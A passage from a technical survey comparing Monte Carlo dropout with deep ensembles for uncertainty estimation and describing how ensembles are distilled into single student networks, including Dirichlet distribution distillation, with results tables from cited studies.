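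The masks then don't capture any uncertainty about the earlier layers, which do most of the interpreting of the input. Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues tried dropout in different parts of their network, which has an encoder that condenses the image and a decoder that turns the result into distances. They scored each version by how far the order of its uncertainties differed from the order of its actual errors, with 0 as a perfect match. At a rate of 0.5 on the computer-generated rooms, dropout throughout the encoder scored 0.097, dropout in the decoder's last layer 0.124, and dropout throughout the decoder 0.132, so the position of the masks mattered more than their number. Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues suggest that a network with no dropout in its encoder learns a fixed representation of the image, so masks in later layers can't capture uncertainty about that representation.

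More dropout isn't always better either. On the real rooms, adding dropout to the decoder as well as the encoder made the distance estimates worse, which Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues attribute to excessive regularisation. The Bayesian derivation requires dropout before every weight layer, but following it in this network would have reduced accuracy.

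## Dropout samples compared with separately trained networks

Monte Carlo dropout compares outputs from one trained network, while the members of a deep ensemble share no weights.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures the error on the training examples. A large network has many separate sets of weights with a low loss, and the random start largely determines which one training reaches. High-loss barriers separate these solutions, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, so a method that samples around one solution misses the others.

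Suppose the cows in a set of training photographs always stand on grass. One network may learn to rely mainly on the animal's outline and another on the green background, since either cue works on the training data. The two networks would disagree about a cow on a beach. A dropout mask only removes some of a network's units, so if the full network relies on the background, most of its masked versions will too. Training also pushes the masked versions towards the same answers.

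### Similarity in weights and in predictions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested this explanation by comparing networks in two ways. For the weights, they used cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \frac{\theta_1 \cdot \theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert}$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the lists of all the weights in the two networks. The similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. To compare predictions, they counted how often two networks chose different classes for the same test image. Comparing weights alone can be misleading, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of weights without changing any output.

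Fort and colleagues used several methods, including dropout, to sample variants of trained networks. The variants' weights were often far from the original network's, but their predictions were similar. Networks trained from different random initializations made clearly different predictions.

A fair comparison has to account for accuracy. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of images can disagree on at most 20% of them, and less accurate networks can disagree on more. Fort and colleagues therefore divided the disagreement by the error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. Raising the dropout rate increases disagreement but eventually makes the predictions worse. At a given accuracy, separate training runs disagreed more than samples from dropout or any of the other methods.

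More disagreement is useful for routing only if it occurs on the right inputs, which takes a direct comparison to establish.

### The early comparisons

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared five-member ensembles with Gal and Ghahramani's published dropout results on ten regression datasets. The ensembles had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) on eight of them, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. But dropout had a lower prediction error on eight. On a dataset about energy use, dropout had a typical error of 1.66 and an NLL of 1.99, while the ensemble had an error of 2.09 and an NLL of 1.38. One likely reason for the ensembles' better NLL is that each member predicted a noise level for every input, while dropout assumed the same noise everywhere, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from training several networks.

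Their image experiments are a cleaner test. They trained networks on handwritten digits and used as many dropout passes as ensemble members. The ensembles had better accuracy, NLL and Brier scores. On images of letters, which the networks had not been trained on, entropy rose much faster with extra members than with extra dropout passes, and dropout gave some letters an entropy near zero. When the test set mixed digits and letters, dropout was often wrong even where it was most confident, and a router would have kept those cases.

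Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a larger comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, with ten ensemble members against 128 dropout samples. They trained residual networks, a standard type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. With mild distortion, the methods had similarly low expected calibration errors (ECE). Calibration got worse for all of them as the distortion increased, but least for the ensembles. Temperature scaling, which had worked well on clean images, did worse than both dropout and ensembles on heavily distorted ones.

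Ovadia and colleagues also tested dropout in the last layer only, which saves most of the computation at inference. On distorted images, it did worse than an ordinary network with no sampling.

For text, they trained on posts from ten newsgroups and tested on posts from ten others. Only the ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar posts, which is what a router with an entropy threshold needs. (Dropout had just five samples per post here.)

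Ovadia and colleagues trained a model on 37 million examples to predict ad clicks, then simulated change over time by replacing some of the category values with random ones. The ensemble had a better Brier score than dropout for most replacement probabilities, but dropout scored better when the probability exceeded 60%.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent results are more mixed. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) benchmarked four-member ensembles against ten dropout passes in their software library, *Torch-Uncertainty*. The task was to label every pixel of an image, and the ensembles did best on most metrics.

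*The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared ten dropout passes with an ensemble of networks trained on different splits of the data for detecting heart murmurs in noisy recordings. The ensemble had a lower mean ECE than dropout for one architecture (0.314 versus 0.328), but a higher one for the other (0.222 versus 0.210). These rankings held for every type and strength of noise, so the better method depended on the architecture. Both methods' calibration errors were too large for a clinic to trust their confidences as stated.

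*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared methods for recognising unfamiliar recordings of brain activity from people imagining movement. Dropout's detection score was 0.057 higher than the ensemble's on average across the datasets, with a standard error of 0.010. The ensemble was not significantly better than the confidence of a single network.

*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) lists ensemble methods among its ten baselines, but none of the ten trains several networks separately. The closest is SWAG, which saves a network's weights repeatedly near the end of training, fits a normal distribution to them and samples new weights from it. The results below are for CIFAR-10 over three seeds, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data.

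| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 passes | 87.2% | 0.0185 | 0.421 | 0.842 |
| SWAG, 10 samples | 88.4% | 0.0935 | 0.395 | 0.798 |

Dropout was better on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar images, while SWAG was better on accuracy and NLL. Both methods sample around one training run, so the result shows that such methods can differ greatly, but it provides no evidence about deep ensembles. The paper is also inconsistent about dropout's ECE, which is given as above 0.04 in the text.

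VOLTA, a single-pass method, had an ECE of 0.010, lower than either. But it uses features from a network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, while the baselines were trained only on CIFAR-10. Much of its advantage may therefore come from the extra data. Ray and Srivastava also compared ten dropout passes with one pass of the same VOLTA model, and the AUROCs were 0.833 and 0.831 respectively. The dropout acted only on the small layers after the fixed features, much like the last-layer variant that Ovadia and colleagues had found inadequate.

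### A crash simulation with an overconfident ensemble

An engineering study provides stronger support for dropout. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained networks to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier. The designs differed only in the thickness of two steel parts. Chavare simulated 90 crashes with conventional software, using 85 for training and five for testing. Both methods used the same architecture, with about six million parameters. The dropout method used one network with learned dropout rates and made 50 passes per test crash, while the ensemble had ten networks without dropout.

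The uncertainty band extended two standard deviations on either side of the mean prediction for one point on the front of the beam. Coverage is the share of 101 time steps at which the simulated displacement fell inside the band. It should be about 95% for a well-calibrated normal distribution.

| Test | Dropout error | Dropout band | Dropout coverage | Ensemble error | Ensemble band | Ensemble coverage |
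|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.82% | 14.5 mm | 100% | 2.37% | 2.4 mm | 5% |
| 37 | 3.35% | 14.3 mm | 100% | 2.50% | 3.7 mm | 6% |
| 5 | 4.86% | 12.6 mm | 100% | 2.97% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 33 | 4.99% | 14.1 mm | 100% | 3.06% | 11.1 mm | 67% |
| 83 | 5.50% | 15.3 mm | 100% | 3.56% | 10.0 mm | 65% |

The ensemble was more accurate, with a mean error of 2.89% against 4.50%, but its average coverage was only 42.2%. (The 2.89% is the average of the members' individual errors. The error of their averaged prediction can't be higher than that and is probably lower.)

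Nine of the ten members had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. In tests 16 and 37 their predictions nearly coincided and were wrong in the same direction, so the narrow band missed the true displacement at almost every step. This is a real example of input D from the four-member table. With only two design variables and a flexible network, separate training runs can apparently produce nearly the same function, and then the usual reason for preferring an ensemble no longer applies.

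The evidence that dropout was well calibrated is much weaker. The 101 time steps in each test form one smooth curve, so neighboring steps tend to fall inside or outside the band together. The five tests therefore provide closer to five independent observations than 505. A band that was far too wide would also reach 100% coverage. Chavare acknowledges that the study covers one component, one measured point and five test runs.

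Learning the dropout rates doesn't remove all the tuning either. The rates started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143, and a term with a hand-set weight of 0.001 pulled them towards 0.5. Chavare reports only one starting rate and one weight, so the results don't show how much the width of the band depends on them.

The ensemble also differed slightly from the one Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend, because its members learned to predict displacements but not their own variance. The band therefore reflected only the differences between their predictions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had shown on a toy problem that this kind of spread is a worse measure of uncertainty than one that includes the members' predicted variances. *CLEAR* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which an ensemble's disagreement had a good shape but was far too small. An engineer with some spare simulations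 could correct such an error by multiplying every band by the same constant, but nobody tried this on the bumper.

When choosing which cases to send for full simulation, the widths of the bands matter more than their coverage. The study's stated range for one of the thicknesses is 1.4 to 2.6 mm, but tests 5, 33 and 83 exceed it, at up to 2.79 mm. These tests also have the largest errors under both methods. Selecting the three cases with the widest ensemble bands would have picked exactly these three, while selecting the three with the widest dropout bands would have included only test 83.

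This is only weak evidence in the ensemble's favor, because the wide bands came from a single badly trained member with a test error of 6.69%. That member also raised the average error in those tests. Without it, the ensemble might have been as confident there as in the other two.

### Dropout ensembles

It is possible to use both sources of variation by training several dropout networks from different starts and running each with several masks. The mutual information over all the outputs then splits exactly into two parts:

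$$I_{\text{total}} = I_{\text{between networks}} + \text{average } I_{\text{within a network}}$$

The first part is the mutual information computed from each network's outputs after averaging them over its dropout masks. The second part is the mutual information that Monte Carlo dropout measures on a single network, averaged over the networks.

Suppose one network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 with one dropout mask and 0.8 with another, while a second network gives 0.3 and 0.2. The disagreement between the networks is 0.28 bits and the average disagreement between masks of the same network is 0.01 bits, for a total of 0.29. Someone with only one network would see about 0.01 bits and might conclude that the input was easy. In the crash study, the disagreement between masks was probably the larger part, since the dropout samples varied a lot and nine of the networks hardly differed.

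Fort and colleagues found that the two kinds of variation complement each other, so sampling around each solution improved on using the solutions alone. Toy experiments by Djupskås and colleagues are consistent with this, as several dropout networks together became more uncertain where data were missing.

The benefit of building ensembles from dropout networks may not last as the ensembles grow. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles of approximate Bayesian networks, a family that includes Monte Carlo dropout. The ordinary ensembles consistently did better on data like the training data once the ensembles were large enough. This is indirect evidence about dropout, because the result covers Bayesian approximations in general.

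A dropout ensemble also takes more compute than either method alone. Five networks with ten masks each need five training runs and 50 forward passes per query. The combination makes most sense for someone who has enough compute to train two or three networks but not ten, or who needs a varied teacher for distillation and will run the ensemble only while training the student.

### Whether the ensemble is the right standard

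Most of these comparisons ask how close dropout comes to an ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked instead whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger single network can't. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which splits much as entropy does:

$$U(\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{Var}}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}}$$

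In the four-member table, two members give 0.95 for input B and two give 0.05. The disagreement between members is 0.405 and the members' own uncertainty is 0.095, which add up to 0.5.

Abe and colleagues compared how much ensemble members disagree on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but takes many of its images from another source. As expected, the members disagreed more on the unfamiliar images. But among images on which the members were equally uncertain individually, the average disagreement was almost the same for both datasets. The same held for ImageNet and a newer version of its test set. This suggests that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar data because each is less certain there, and a single network could also show that uncertainty.

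The variance equals the amount by which averaging the members lowers the Brier score, if the score sums over classes. For input B, the members score 0.905 on average and the ensemble scores 0.5, whichever class is correct, and the difference of 0.405 is the variance. Averaging therefore helps most on the inputs where the members disagree most.

Abe and colleagues found that a larger network helped on much the same inputs as an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, and both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The two models' improvements over a single ResNet-18 on individual CIFAR-10 images had a correlation of 0.81. Across many architectures, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout also did about as well on shifted data as single networks with the same performance on ordinary data.

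Ovadia and colleagues found something different in 2019. Doubling the number of filters in their single networks brought no improvement under medium or heavy distortion. The two findings are compatible because doubling the filters gives a network only about four times as many weights, while the ensemble had ten times as many, and the wider network was not guaranteed to match the ensemble on clean images. Abe and colleagues compared models that did match. They concede that such a single network isn't always easy to train, and that ensembling remains a simple and reliable way to improve a model.

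Their result on disagreement may also depend on the kind of shift, since they studied new or distorted images of familiar classes. Malinin and colleagues tested scene photographs from outside the ensemble's classes, and mutual information detected these better than total uncertainty did. This suggests that disagreement can add information beyond the members' own uncertainty.

An ensemble is therefore a useful reference, but matching it is a poor measure of success. Ensembles can be overconfident, as in the crash study, and a substitute that copied one perfectly would be overconfident too. A better test for a router is how many errors remain at the same referral rate and with the same amount of computation, with a larger single network among the candidates. Abe and colleagues' findings are encouraging for distillation because they show that one network can match an ensemble's predictions.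 But that network was wider than each ensemble member, and a student is often no larger than one member.

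## Distilling the ensemble's average prediction

Distillation is meant to compensate for the student's small size by changing its training targets. In average distillation, the simplest and most common form, the student learns to reproduce the ensemble's mean prediction.

### Training the student

An engineer runs every member on a set of inputs, the transfer data, and averages the members' probabilities for each input. The transfer data are often just the ensemble's own training set, but this step needs no labels, so unlabeled inputs will do as well. The student then trains to bring its own probabilities $q$ close to the average $\bar p$, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence over the $N$ transfer inputs:

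$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{KL}\bigl(\bar p(x_i)\,\|\,q(x_i)\bigr) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k(x_i)\log\frac{\bar p_k(x_i)}{q_k(x_i)}$$

Suppose the ensemble gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The divergence is 0.17 nats. Its slope with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the ensemble's. The slopes are therefore 0.2, −0.15 and −0.05, so the next training step lowers the first logit and raises the other two. If the first class is the true one, training on the label would instead push the student's 0.9 towards 1.

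On training images, the ensemble's average prediction is often so close to 1 for one class that it hardly differs from a label. A temperature $\tau$ above 1 raises the smaller probabilities. Distillation divides the logits of both teacher and student by $\tau$ before the softmax and multiplies the loss by $\tau^2$ to keep the gradients from shrinking. At a temperature of 2.5, target probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001 become 0.82, 0.13 and 0.05. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

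In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled ensembles of three networks that fitted their training images almost perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the student was no better than one distilled from a single network, while a temperature of 4 worked well. Malinin and colleagues tried four temperatures and chose 2.5 based on accuracy, but the best temperature for uncertainty estimation may be different.

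### Why the disagreement disappears

In the four-member example, the members agree on input A and disagree on input B, but their average is an even split on both, so the student gets the same target for each. If the student copies that target perfectly, a router that uses total uncertainty would refer both cases, just as it would with the ensemble's predictions. But the student's output doesn't distinguish A, which is ambiguous, from B, which is unfamiliar, so it doesn't help decide which kind of example to collect for the next round of training.

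Training the student on each member's output separately, without averaging, doesn't help. The average divergence from the members to the student splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,q) = I + \text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

The mutual information $I$ doesn't depend on the student, so it adds a constant to the loss (0.71 bits for input B) and has no effect on training. A student can represent disagreement only if its output can describe more than one list of probabilities, as with the Dirichlet students in the next section.

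This may be a small loss when the goal is to find a classifier's own mistakes, since confidence in the averaged prediction did better than mutual information on CIFAR-100. It can be a serious loss when the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, trained ten networks to translate English into German and then gave them French sentences. A variant of mutual information distinguished the French sentences from English ones with an AUROC of 0.736. The entropy of the averaged prediction had an AUROC of 0.250 and the student's entropy 0.156, so the student was usually more certain about French than about English. A likely reason is that the networks copied the French words into the output, which is easy to predict.

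Reversing the student's score would catch the French sentences, but it would miss English sentences with scrambled words, which the student's entropy detected with an AUROC of 0.795.

### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar images

Distillation doesn't always preserve even the ensemble's average prediction. Malinin and colleagues distilled their 100 VGG-16 networks into a single VGG-16 network. They used the CIFAR-100 training images as transfer data and, for the last column of the table, added images from CIFAR-10, which has different classes. LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, served as the unfamiliar data, and the scores for it are based on total uncertainty.

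| Measure | Single network | Ensemble | Student | Student with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 28.2% |
| NLL | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.019 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.740 |
| AUROC for LSUN | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.738 | 0.806 |

Without the extra images, the student closed 59% of the gap in error rate between the single network and the ensemble, but only 14% of the gap in calibration. Allowing for variation between runs, it was no better than the single network at ranking mistakes; it was worse at detecting the scenes.

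The choice of transfer data probably explains much of this. The student was distilled on the same images the ensemble members were trained on, where their predictions were mostly confident and agreed with each other. On new images the members disagree more, which lowers the confidence of their average and keeps it well calibrated. The student is never trained on those less confident averages, so it has to extrapolate from the ensemble's predictions on the training images.

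An experiment by Stanton and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained an ensemble on half of the CIFAR-100 training images, then distilled one student on the same half and another on the other half. The student distilled on the unseen half was better calibrated and matched the ensemble more closely, but it was less accurate. A third student, distilled on both halves, had the advantages of both.

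Adding the CIFAR-10 images closed 91% of the calibration gap, but extra images do not always help. When Malinin and colleagues added extra images when distilling ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the students' calibration and detection of LSUN scenes hardly changed. Stanton and colleagues added random noise or photographs of house numbers to the transfer data, and the students got worse on every measure.

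Ryabinin and colleagues got better results on ImageNet with an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks and a student of the same architecture. They measured the ECE on ordinary test images and on three other test sets. ImageNet-C contains distorted photographs, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because image classifiers mislabel them.

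| Test images | Single network | Ensemble | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.113 | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.213 | 0.098 | 0.161 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.511 | 0.420 | 0.466 |

On ordinary images, the student was better calibrated than the ensemble it learned from, though this could be partly luck. Averaging often makes an ensemble slightly underconfident. If this ensemble was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of about 77%, a student that copied its confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated, because the student was right only 77% of the time.

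The ImageNet student could also learn more about uncertainty from its transfer data than the CIFAR-100 student could. A ResNet-50 with standard training doesn't fit ImageNet's training photographs perfectly, so the ensemble's average prediction is still uncertain for many of them. The student can learn to reproduce that uncertainty on similar test photographs.

The loss does not constrain how the student treats a sculpture or a cartoon, though. The ensemble's average becomes less confident on such images because its ten networks extrapolate differently, while the student has only one way of extrapolating. This fits the table, where the student kept 79% of the ensemble's calibration advantage on distorted photographs but only 45% on the artistic versions in ImageNet-R. The student was right 37% of the time on ImageNet-R, and if its calibration error there was all overconfidence, its average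 confidence was about 53%. A router with a fixed confidence threshold would keep many cases that it should refer.

The ranking shows a similar pattern. When Ryabinin and colleagues used entropy to tell each altered set from ordinary images, the student's AUROC was between the single network's and the ensemble's on all three. On ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside the 1,000 classes, it was 0.484, compared with 0.507 for the single network and 0.546 for the ensemble. So in both studies, average distillation gave no help with objects from unknown classes, or even did harm. (ImageNet-O is an unusually hard test, on which even the ensemble's entropy was little better than chance.)

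### How closely students follow their teachers

All of this assumes that the student at least matches the ensemble on familiar inputs. Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity, or how often student and teacher choose the same class for a test image. Students of five-member ensembles agreed with their teachers on about 85% of CIFAR-100 images and 88% of ImageNet images. These figures overstate the effect of distillation, because students that had learned from a completely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble almost as much.

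The student's size was not the main reason it failed to match the teacher. Doubling its depth raised agreement by only two or three percentage points, and a student with the same architecture as a single teacher also failed to match it, although it could in principle have copied that teacher exactly. With more transfer data, the student matched the teacher slightly better on test images but worse on the transfer data.

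Stanton and colleagues concluded that the training process fails to find the right weights. They distilled a small network into another with the same architecture, and the student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after the usual 300 passes through the data and on only 83% after 5,000. They also started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, training ended in a different solution, but at 37.5% the student agreed with the teacher almost perfectly. This helps explain why students fail to match their teachers, but the method can't be used to distill an ensemble, which has no single set of weights to start from.

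Low fidelity doesn't necessarily harm accuracy, and a student can even be more accurate than a single teacher because it fails to copy that teacher's predictions. Fidelity matters more for uncertainty. Among students distilled from ensembles, the one with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. Larger ensembles were also easier to imitate. Agreement was still rising at 12 members, although the student's accuracy stopped improving at about four.

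Later research has confirmed the gap and clarified when it narrows. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students only a fraction of the teacher's training data. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy from 35% to 61%, compared with a gain of two percentage points on the full dataset. The gain was larger where distillation had increased the student's agreement with the teacher more. Lanzillotta and colleagues present this as a revision of the 2021 conclusions, but fidelity never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher.

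Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, compared students with independent networks trained on the labels alone. Their teachers were single networks, not ensembles. One teacher had fitted 99.98% of its TinyImageNet training images. Its students disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images, compared with 15.3% for the independent networks, so distillation had transferred almost nothing. Another teacher had trained on heavily distorted images and fitted only 84% of them. Its students disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images, compared with 19.6% for the independent networks. This is more evidence that distillation transfers little through examples the teacher has already memorised.

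When knowledge did transfer, the students copied the teacher's mistakes more than its correct answers. With the less fitted teacher, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on its wrong answers and by far less on its right ones. This may be partly because independent networks already agree on most of the right answers, which leaves less room for improvement. The copied mistakes still matter for a system that escalates from student to teacher, because the teacher cannot correct an error it also makes.

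*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) reports that students also tend to exaggerate the teacher's confidence, and that with images they do so mainly where that confidence is low. If students only stretched the confidence scale, cases would keep the same ranking by confidence and only calibration would get worse.

### Can temperature scaling repair the student?

Temperature scaling is the obvious remedy for poor calibration. It uses the same operation as the temperature in distillation, but only after training. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that flag harmful content, fitting a single temperature per model reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but didn't change the share of errors among the cases kept at each referral rate.

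The formula shows why. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies temperature scaling to the confidence $s$ that a language model states in words, treating it as the probability that the answer is correct:

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=2$, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.67. A higher $s$ always gives a higher $s_T$, so the ranking stays the same.

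Temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. For example, a network with ten classes might give one image 0.5 for each of two classes and almost nothing for the rest, and give another image 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the other nine. The second image starts with the higher confidence, but at a temperature of 2 its confidence drops to 0.27 while the first image's stays at 0.5.

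Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) examined 523 existing ImageNet classifiers and found that temperature scaling usually improved the AUROC for detecting errors. Rabanser and Papernot saw little benefit on CIFAR-100, so the effect seems to depend on the model. Comparing the AUROC before and after scaling takes little compute.

A temperature fitted on held-out images could probably remove much of the CIFAR-100 student's ECE of 0.082, but it is unlikely to raise the student's rejection ratio to the ensemble's level. It would help the ImageNet student even less, because that student's ECE on ordinary images is already 0.016. The fitted temperature would therefore be close to 1 and would leave the ECE of 0.161 on artistic images almost unchanged.

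Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of models that differed in only one part of their training. Distillation improved both AUROC and ECE more than any other method they examined, including pretraining on a larger dataset. The students improved even when the teacher was much worse on both measures. This advantage can't have come from copying the teacher, so distillation must also act as a form of regularisation. The result is a reason to try distillation, but because the teachers were generally single models, it provides little evidence about how much of an ensemble's uncertainty distillation preserves.

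### A language-model ensemble and its student

Distillation can look much more successful when loss is the only measure. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained eight language models with 300 million parameters each on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The best single model of this size had a loss (average NLL per token) of 3.57. The ensemble, which averaged the members' logits instead of their probabilities, reached 3.32. They had the ensemble generate text without a prompt, then trained a 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of this text and the original data. The student's loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the computation per query.

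A low loss requires good average predictions, regardless of how much the members disagree. The student could not have learned about that disagreement from the generated text either. If half the members give one next word high probability and half give another high probability, the ensemble will generate each word about half the time. It will do the same if every member gives the two words equal probability, so the student is trained on the same text in both cases.

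Kim and colleagues also trained a student on text from a single model of the same size, and its loss fell to about 3.43. That is two-thirds of the improvement that the ensemble's student achieved, even though a single teacher has no disagreement between members. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation. Evaluating a student for use in a router also requires checking whether its uncertainty picks out the same cases as the ensemble's would.

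## Distilling the ensemble's spread into a Dirichlet distribution

Average distillation loses the members' disagreement because the student outputs only one list of class probabilities. In distribution distillation, the student instead learns to output a distribution over such lists that resembles the spread of the members' predictions. Malinin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2019 and chose the Dirichlet distribution because it has exact formulas for all the uncertainty measures they needed.

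### What a Dirichlet distribution describes

A Dirichlet distribution over $K$ classes has $K$ positive parameters, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_K$. It gives a list of probabilities $p$ the density

$$\text{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_k \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The mean probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$. The sum $\alpha_0$, called the precision or concentration, determines how closely the lists cluster around that mean.

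For example, parameters of 7, 2 and 1 give the same mean probabilities as parameters of 70, 20 and 10, namely 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. But the standard deviation of the first probability is 0.14 with the smaller parameters and 0.05 with the larger ones. A high precision therefore describes an ensemble whose members agree. If every parameter is 1, all lists of probabilities are equally likely. Parameters below 1 push the density towards the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability. This describes an ensemble whose members are confident in different classes.

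The table shows the Dirichlet distributions that best fit three of the inputs from the four-member example, with mutual information in bits.

| Input | Member outputs for class 1 | Best-fitting parameters | Ensemble's mutual information | Dirichlet's mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | equal, growing without limit | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
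| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 12.5, 12.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The fit is nearly exact for C but not for B, where the members split into two groups. A Dirichlet distribution can't put its density only at 0.95 and 0.05, so it also covers the values in between, and part of the disagreement appears as ambiguity. The ranking is unchanged, with B far above C and C above A.

### Training the student and reading its uncertainty

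The student can have the same architecture as an ordinary classifier. The Dirichlet's parameters are the exponentials of the student's logits, $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, so its mean prediction is the usual softmax. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so it has no effect in ordinary training, but it changes the Dirichlet's precision. For example, adding 2.3 to each logit multiplies every parameter by about ten, which turns 7, 2 and 1 into 70, 20 and 10.

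Malinin and colleagues ran all the members on the transfer data and kept each member's prediction instead of only the average. They then trained the student to make those predictions as likely as possible. For one input, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_k) - \ln\Gamma(\alpha_0) - \sum_{k}(\alpha_k - 1)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln p_{m,k}$$

where $p_{m,k}$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to class $k$. The loss depends on the members only through the average logarithms of their probabilities, so the mean of the fitted distribution need not equal the ensemble's average prediction. A member's probability can also round to exactly zero, which has no logarithm. They avoided this by mixing each prediction with a tiny share (0.0001) of the uniform distribution.

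Training on this loss is difficult at first. On training images, the members usually put nearly all their probability on one class, while a new student's distribution is centered on an even split and has little density near the corners. The remedy is temperature annealing. Dividing the logits of both members and student by a temperature of 10 moves the two distributions closer together. Training stays at that temperature for a while, lowers it steadily to 1 and then continues at 1, so that the student finishes on the members' real predictions. The starting temperature had to be at least 5, and 20 was no better than 10. (Average distillation does not need annealing, which made it less accurate.)

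After training, one forward pass gives the parameters, and the members' average entropy has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[H(p)] = \sum_{k}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\bigl[\psi(\alpha_0+1) - \psi(\alpha_k+1)\bigr]$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$, and the result is in nats. Subtracting this result from the entropy of the mean prediction gives the mutual information, which measures disagreement. For Dirichlet parameters of 7, 2 and 1, total uncertainty is 1.16 bits, of which 1.03 are aleatoric and 0.13 are disagreement. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses the same formulas for students distilled from language models.

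The ensemble can have far fewer than 100 members. When Malinin and colleagues tried smaller ensembles, students distilled from 20 members did better than those distilled from five, but using more than 20 brought no clear gain.

### Why the loss fails with many classes

Malinin and colleagues worked with at most 200 classes. Ryabinin and colleagues tried the same loss on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and on a translation model with a 40,000-token vocabulary, and training did not begin to converge in either case.

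They traced the problem to the slope of the loss with respect to each logit:

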